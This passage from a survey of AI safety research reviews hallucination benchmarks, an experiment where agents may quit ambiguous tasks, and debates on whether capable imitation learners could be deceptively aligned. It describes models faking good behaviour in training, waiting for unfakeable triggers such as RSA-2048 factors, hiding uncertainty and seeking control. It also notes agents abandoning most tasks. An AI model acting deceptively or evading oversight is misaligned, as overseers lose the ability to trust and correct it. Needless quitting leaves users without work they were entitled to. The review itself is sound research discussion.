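| Equally knowledgeable, more cautious | 79 | 1 | 20 | 5% | 78 |
| Less knowledgeable, cautious | 10 | 5 | 85 | 6% | 5 |

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give untrustworthy answers. The third model's rate is low, but a third of its definite answers (5 out of 15) are wrong, compared with about 13% for Fable 5.2.

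The hallucination rate also counts a reasonable answer that turns out wrong the same as a blind guess that does. Under the net score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving, but about four in ten such answers will be wrong and raise the hallucination rate. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 turned one of its nine remaining responses into a correct answer, its 12 errors would be divided by 20 questions instead of 21, and its rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

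Developers can change hallucination rates quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original questions in late 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% less than a year later, though on a different question set. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain on the firm's overall index to lower hallucination. Knowledge and caution can also change separately. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly and had a net score of 4.8, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. Fable 5.2 is far more accurate but has a similar rate.

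The firm's overall index now includes a version of the reform that Kalai and colleagues propose. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate makes up 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4% without losing accuracy, it would gain almost 3 points on the index, which matters when the top models are only a few points apart.

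All these questions concern recorded facts. They don't show whether a model would notice that it lacks evidence about one manager's judgement.

### When an agent may quit a task

A wrong action can do more damage than a wrong answer. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. Another language model simulated the tools in the 144 tasks. The user's instructions were harmless but left out something important, and the simulator created situations likely to cause mistakes. In one example, the user asks the agent to give "Alice Smith" delivery access to a home without specifying which person they mean.

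Each agent attempted every task under three prompts. The standard prompt did not mention quitting. The "simple" prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. The "specified" prompt required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model then scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

On average, the simple prompt raised safety by 0.17, while the specified prompt raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied greatly between models:

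| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, specified prompt | Helpfulness, standard prompt | Helpfulness, specified prompt | Tasks quit, specified prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 8% |

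Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. But the evaluator must have given some helpfulness credit for quitting. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 104 of the 144 tasks, so if quitting always scored zero, a perfect 3 on each of the other 40 would have given it an average of only 0.83. Its actual average was 1.03. The small average loss of 0.03 in helpfulness therefore does not mean that users got nearly as much work done.

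The experiment also lacks a control prompt that urges caution without offering the option to quit. The specified prompt mentions risks and safety as well as quitting, so urging caution alone might have produced some of the gain. Plaut, who worked on the study, acknowledges this and plans to add such a control.

Quitting may also be more drastic than necessary. Two of the four conditions in the specified prompt concern missing information, which the user could often supply. An agent that asked which Alice Smith should have access could then finish the task. The experiment did not compare quitting with asking a user who replies, so it does not show how many of Claude 4 Sonnet's 104 abandoned tasks needed only one more fact. Quit rates on deliberately difficult, simulated tasks also do not indicate how often agents in everyday use stop to ask.

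## Arguments about very capable imitators

An agent that quits a task because a detail is missing shows that it is uncertain. Some researchers worry about a far more capable imitator that would behave like its demonstrator throughout training and later pursue its own aims. No experiment has settled how likely this is, so researchers on both sides rely on arguments.

### How an imitator could come to have its own aims

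People plan, so a model that predicts them well probably has to reproduce their planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) expects training to only approximate the human process, and the approximation may plan towards something people do not want. In his example, a person plans a limited number of steps ahead, but the imitator learns the same process without the limit. Suppose the office manager plans one budget year at a time. An imitator that planned for all future years might send the same replies to ordinary requests, yet have a reason to gain control of the budget. Krueger is unsure how much this matters, since small errors in copying a person may be harmless and developers might be able to exclude models that plan.

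In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a more deliberate failure, which they called deceptive alignment. A model with its own goal recognises that it is in training and behaves well so that training leaves the goal intact. Once in use, it pursues that goal. In their terms, a mesa-optimizer is a learned process that searches for ways to reach a goal, and inner alignment is the problem of making that goal match the intended one. Plaut treats the end of supervision as a distribution shift. We cannot tell a deceptive model from a faithful one using records from supervised contexts, just as we could not tell the generous manager from the strict one using domestic records.

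Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, states the worry without relying on an account of how such a process arises. A large set of candidate models contains some harmful ones. Powerful training selects models that fit the data very well, and some of the harmful ones will. For Demski, the core problem is that nobody has an argument that rules out these harmful models.

### The case that imitation is safe

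Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, place the burden of proof on those who think very capable imitators threaten human survival. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, but training pushes it to be indistinguishable from a person.

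Nobody in the records had the option of total control, so the records provide little evidence of what people would do with it. But an imitator that also copies the limits of human planning would be unlikely to gain that option. Cohen and Hutter dispute six arguments for the opposite conclusion.

They reply to Krueger that the records do distinguish human planning from unlimited planning. People spend hours on the wording of a paper, but never take over the world first to ensure success. A model that planned like a person in most contexts and without limit in a few would be needlessly complicated. This reply is convincing where the records show the limits of a person's planning. It is weaker in the budget example if a planner who looked further ahead would have sent exactly the same replies.

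A deceptive model needs the unusual beliefs that it is a program on a computer on Earth, that its current outputs affect how training changes it, and that its later outputs will affect the world. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation training does not require these beliefs, because each computation ends before the next update and is judged only on its accuracy. However, in the discussion of Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Hubinger pointed out that a competitive model will have access to text from the internet, which can reveal the date and the model's stage of development. Such a model could even wait for a signal that its developers cannot fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored.

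Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a deceptive model could survive training. They argue that some part of the network must compute what the person would do, or the imitation would fail. During training, the deceptive part only has to let that answer through, which takes essentially no computation. Training updates would therefore tend to repurpose its parameters for something more useful. Similarly, a network that had learned to recognise both pictures and music would gradually lose its skill with music if training continued on pictures alone. They do not consider the argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

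Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, which gives some part of it the goal of predicting accurately. This part would try to seize control of more resources because they would help it predict. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would not expect its choices to affect the outside world, because in all its experience they have affected only the computation behind the next prediction. A model in which its choices also change the outside world fits that experience equally well, but needs an extra rule for how they do so. Detailed knowledge of Earth does not supply this rule, because facts about what a computer does don't determine what would happen if it did something else. The reply is weaker for an assistant that later reads people's answers to its own emails, because those answers could be evidence that its choices affect the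 world.

Yudkowsky has also argued that a model able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must be able to reason that way itself, and that this ability could lead it to seek control. Cohen and Hutter distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. To predict how someone would start a computer factory, an imitator may work out which emails to send, but the plan can't produce a factory until someone sends them. The imitator sends an email only if it predicts that the person would.

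In Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story, a model comes to see itself as a superintelligent character about to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator would continue such a story as a human author would, and that no human author knows a plan that would work.

The remaining argument, published by Paul Christiano in 2016, concerns predictors that consider a vast range of explanations for their data. One explanation is that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data to gain a predictor's trust. They would then insert a false prediction at an important moment for their own ends. Christiano thinks this argument is possibly, but not probably, correct for the systems people will build. Cohen and Hutter object that the beings would have to pick our world from a range of important and exploitable worlds. They argue that a predictor could use that range directly, which gives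 a shorter explanation because it leaves out the beings.

Their argument covers only imitation. Many current assistants also learn from rewards, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* showed that optimisation can bring out behaviour that an imitator would otherwise rarely produce. Demski had objected to this kind of defence in 2021, because refuting each proposed explanation of how harmful models arise does not show that they are absent.

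### Asking when plausible models disagree

Developers who cannot rule out harmful models might still contain them. Cohen proposed the pessimistic imitator for this purpose in a 2021 post. When its leading candidate models disagree, it asks its human demonstrator what to do. A deceptive candidate has to depart from the demonstrator's behaviour to achieve anything. If the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading candidates at that moment, the candidates disagree. The imitator is then likely to ask, and the demonstrator's answer counts against the deceptive candidate.

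Hubinger first objected that this assumed the problem away, since real training produces a neural network, not a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the Bayesian calculation stands for the training process, which selects among models that may be harmful. Hubinger withdrew the objection but still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training differs from the ideal. Ordinary training, for example, improves one model step by step and never produces a ranked list of candidates.

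Kosoy suggested training several networks from random starting points and comparing them. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they could all fail together. When Vlad Mikulik raised a similar concern, Cohen agreed that he had solved the problem only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Kosoy also noted that the method does not address a model that acts through the physical side effects of its computation rather than through its answers.

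Demski considers a different weakness decisive. A harmful candidate cannot determine the imitator's action, but by disagreeing with other candidates it can determine when the imitator asks for help. For example, a self-driving car might request help in the middle of avoiding a crash. Each harmful candidate can cause only a limited number of these requests, because the person's answers reduce its weight, but a large set may contain many such candidates.

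### Is the person's policy likely enough?

The defence also works only if the true policy stays in the top set, so that policy's prior weight w must be well above the caution setting α. Koen Holtman gave an example with 10 billion equally likely candidates, one of them correct. With α = 0.0001, the top set holds only 10,000 candidates, and the chance that it includes the correct one is one in a million. If the correct one is left out and all the others turn harmful at the same moment, the imitator sees no disagreement and does not ask for help. With α = 10⁻¹¹, all 10 billion stay in the set, and the imitator can ask in time.

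A small w also means the imitator has to ask more questions. In the discussion below the post, Christiano imagined N candidates and N dangerous decisions. On all but one of the decisions, a single wrong candidate disagrees with the others, which are correct. On the remaining decision, every wrong candidate predicts the same disastrous action and only the true policy disagrees. The imitator cannot tell that decision from the others, so it has to ask every time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano put w for a real person below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, a number with about 30 trillion zeros after the decimal point.

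Demski doubts that an exact copy of the person would be among the candidates. Even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten settings each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities to consider.

Cohen agreed that his bound is no better than Christiano's example suggests, but called the example preposterous as a description of the real world. He expects a single paragraph of someone's writing to contradict at least half of the candidates that start with more weight than the true policy. If each paragraph ruled out only half, it would still take about 100 trillion paragraphs to offset a weight as small as the one in Christiano's example. Cohen argued that once those candidates were ruled out, only good predictors of people would remain, and the result would then depend on the weight of the true policy relative to the harmful candidates.

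Kosoy sketched a rule based on this ratio, for yes-or-no decisions by a demonstrator who always decides the same case the same way. Let δ be the lowest prior weight the true policy could have, and let ε be the highest combined weight of all harmful candidates. The imitator totals the weights of the remaining candidates that predict each answer. It gives the answer with more weight if the lead is larger than ε or if no remaining candidate predicts the other answer. Otherwise, it asks. Harmful candidates have too little weight to reverse a lead larger than ε, so the imitator answers as the harmless candidates would on their own.

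The number of questions is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

At first, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the imitator asks, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. Once that weight falls to about ε, each answer removes at least one candidate of weight at least δ. If δ is one in a trillion and ε is 100 times larger, the imitator asks about 133 questions, rather than the trillion expected from 1/w. A tiny prior weight for the person therefore matters much less if the harmful candidates are also very unlikely.

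Christiano accepted this result for consistent demonstrators. For those who vary their choices, he expected the number of questions to depend on (ε/δ)², which is 10,000 in the same example. But he saw a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If models take a trillion bits to describe, the intended model could easily need 100 bits more than a harmful one. At a billion questions a second, 2¹⁰⁰ questions would take about 40 trillion years.

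Cohen guessed that the intended model needs fewer bits than a harmful one. He reasoned that a harmful model has to work out what the person would do and also decide when to depart from it, so a model that only does the first should be simpler. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He added that if Cohen were right, the simplest model that fits the data would be safe, and there would be no need to ask the person questions. Cohen said that he did expect this, and that he was working on the problem in case he was wrong.

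They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many harmful models to act at the same important moments, so that one question would expose them together. Christiano thought competent models would avoid moments when the imitator was likely to ask. The bounds show that asking could work with a reasonable number of questions if ε/δ is modest, but without an estimate of that ratio, they give no reason to believe that it is.

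### Can an imitator learn as people do?

Imitation may not be able to produce such capable systems. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes doubts that it can reproduce what people learn over years. A model's weights stay fixed once imitation training ends, so to copy someone who keeps learning, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another learner's weights using only its temporary activations. Byrnes considers this impossible.

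An imitator could learn from every version of a self-taught chess program, from beginner to grandmaster. Byrnes's reasoning implies that the imitator still could not continue the series to far superhuman play unless it ran a learning process like the program's. The opposing view is that a model can imitate learning itself, so a good enough copy of a person would learn because people learn. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a middle position, in which the model works something out within a single long text and then trains on the result, so that it no longer needs the text.

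Centaur's performance weakly supports Byrnes's argument, because the model adapted poorly when the better slot machine changed during a game. But this result comes from one model in a short task, so it is little evidence of what larger models could learn over months.

If Byrnes is right, developers who want a system that keeps improving will have to add another kind of learning, and Cohen and Hutter's safety argument will no longer apply to the resulting system. An assistant that first copied the manager and then learned from staff ratings could gradually stop deciding as she would. Retraining it on her new decisions would avoid this, but only if she keeps making decisions herself.

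### Copying how people generalise

Even a model that can generalise far may do so in a way people would reject. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation*, describes a proposal, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, for copying the way people generalise. In her example, a program learns dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands on snow, but the new photographs show some huskies on grass. "Huskies look like wolves" and "huskies are pictures with white at the bottom" fit the old photographs equally well. People find the first idea far more plausible, and the method uses that judgement:

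1. People rate how plausible various written instructions are, and how likely each label would be if the instructions were true. Models learn to imitate these ratings.
2. A search looks for the instructions with the best combination of plausibility and fit to the labelled photographs. People keep rating the instructions under consideration, so the models do not have to judge unfamiliar ones.
3. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs.
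4. A final model learns from these labels and handles the remaining new photographs.

The score of a set of instructions z is

log(plausibility of z) + the sum of log(probability of each known label, given z).

Suppose there are 20 photographs of huskies, and both ideas give each correct label a probability of 0.95:

| Instructions | Plausibility | Fit to the photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
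| Huskies look like wolves | 1 in 100 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Huskies are pictures with white at the bottom | 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.0 | −14.8 |

People generalize from the old photographs to the new ones, so the final model never has to. Each model works on the same kind of case it trained on.

Barnes calls this more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard, and words may be a poor way to convey some knowledge, such as how proteins fold. The instructions could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But a snow detector mislabeled "husky" would still do well on the old photographs, so people would have to understand the network well enough to notice the error.

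The office assistant's policy depends on who judges the candidate rules. A panel of strangers might find it plausible that a manager treats foreign and domestic requests alike, even if this manager does not, and the assistant would then follow a sensible policy that isn't hers. If she judged the rules herself, she could settle many foreign requests at once, though people do not always decide as they expect to.

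### A learner that avoids asking

A learner with aims other than imitation might hide its uncertainty to avoid giving up control. This is a greater risk for systems that decide for themselves when to request help than for the pessimistic imitator. In the pessimistic imitator, a separate calculation compares the candidates, and no single candidate can prevent a request for help.

Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He replies that he intends requests for help as part of the training meant to align the agent, not as a way to catch a misaligned one after release. That training can continue while the agent is in use. The designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, which gives it a reason to ask for help and learn more. His example is the learner that asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations and comes to perform nearly as well as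 the mentor.

This reply works only if the agent learns to ask before it acquires aims that give it a reason not to. Sensible requests during training would not prove that it had learned this in time, because a deceptive agent could make the same requests. Developers would need some other way to detect deception.
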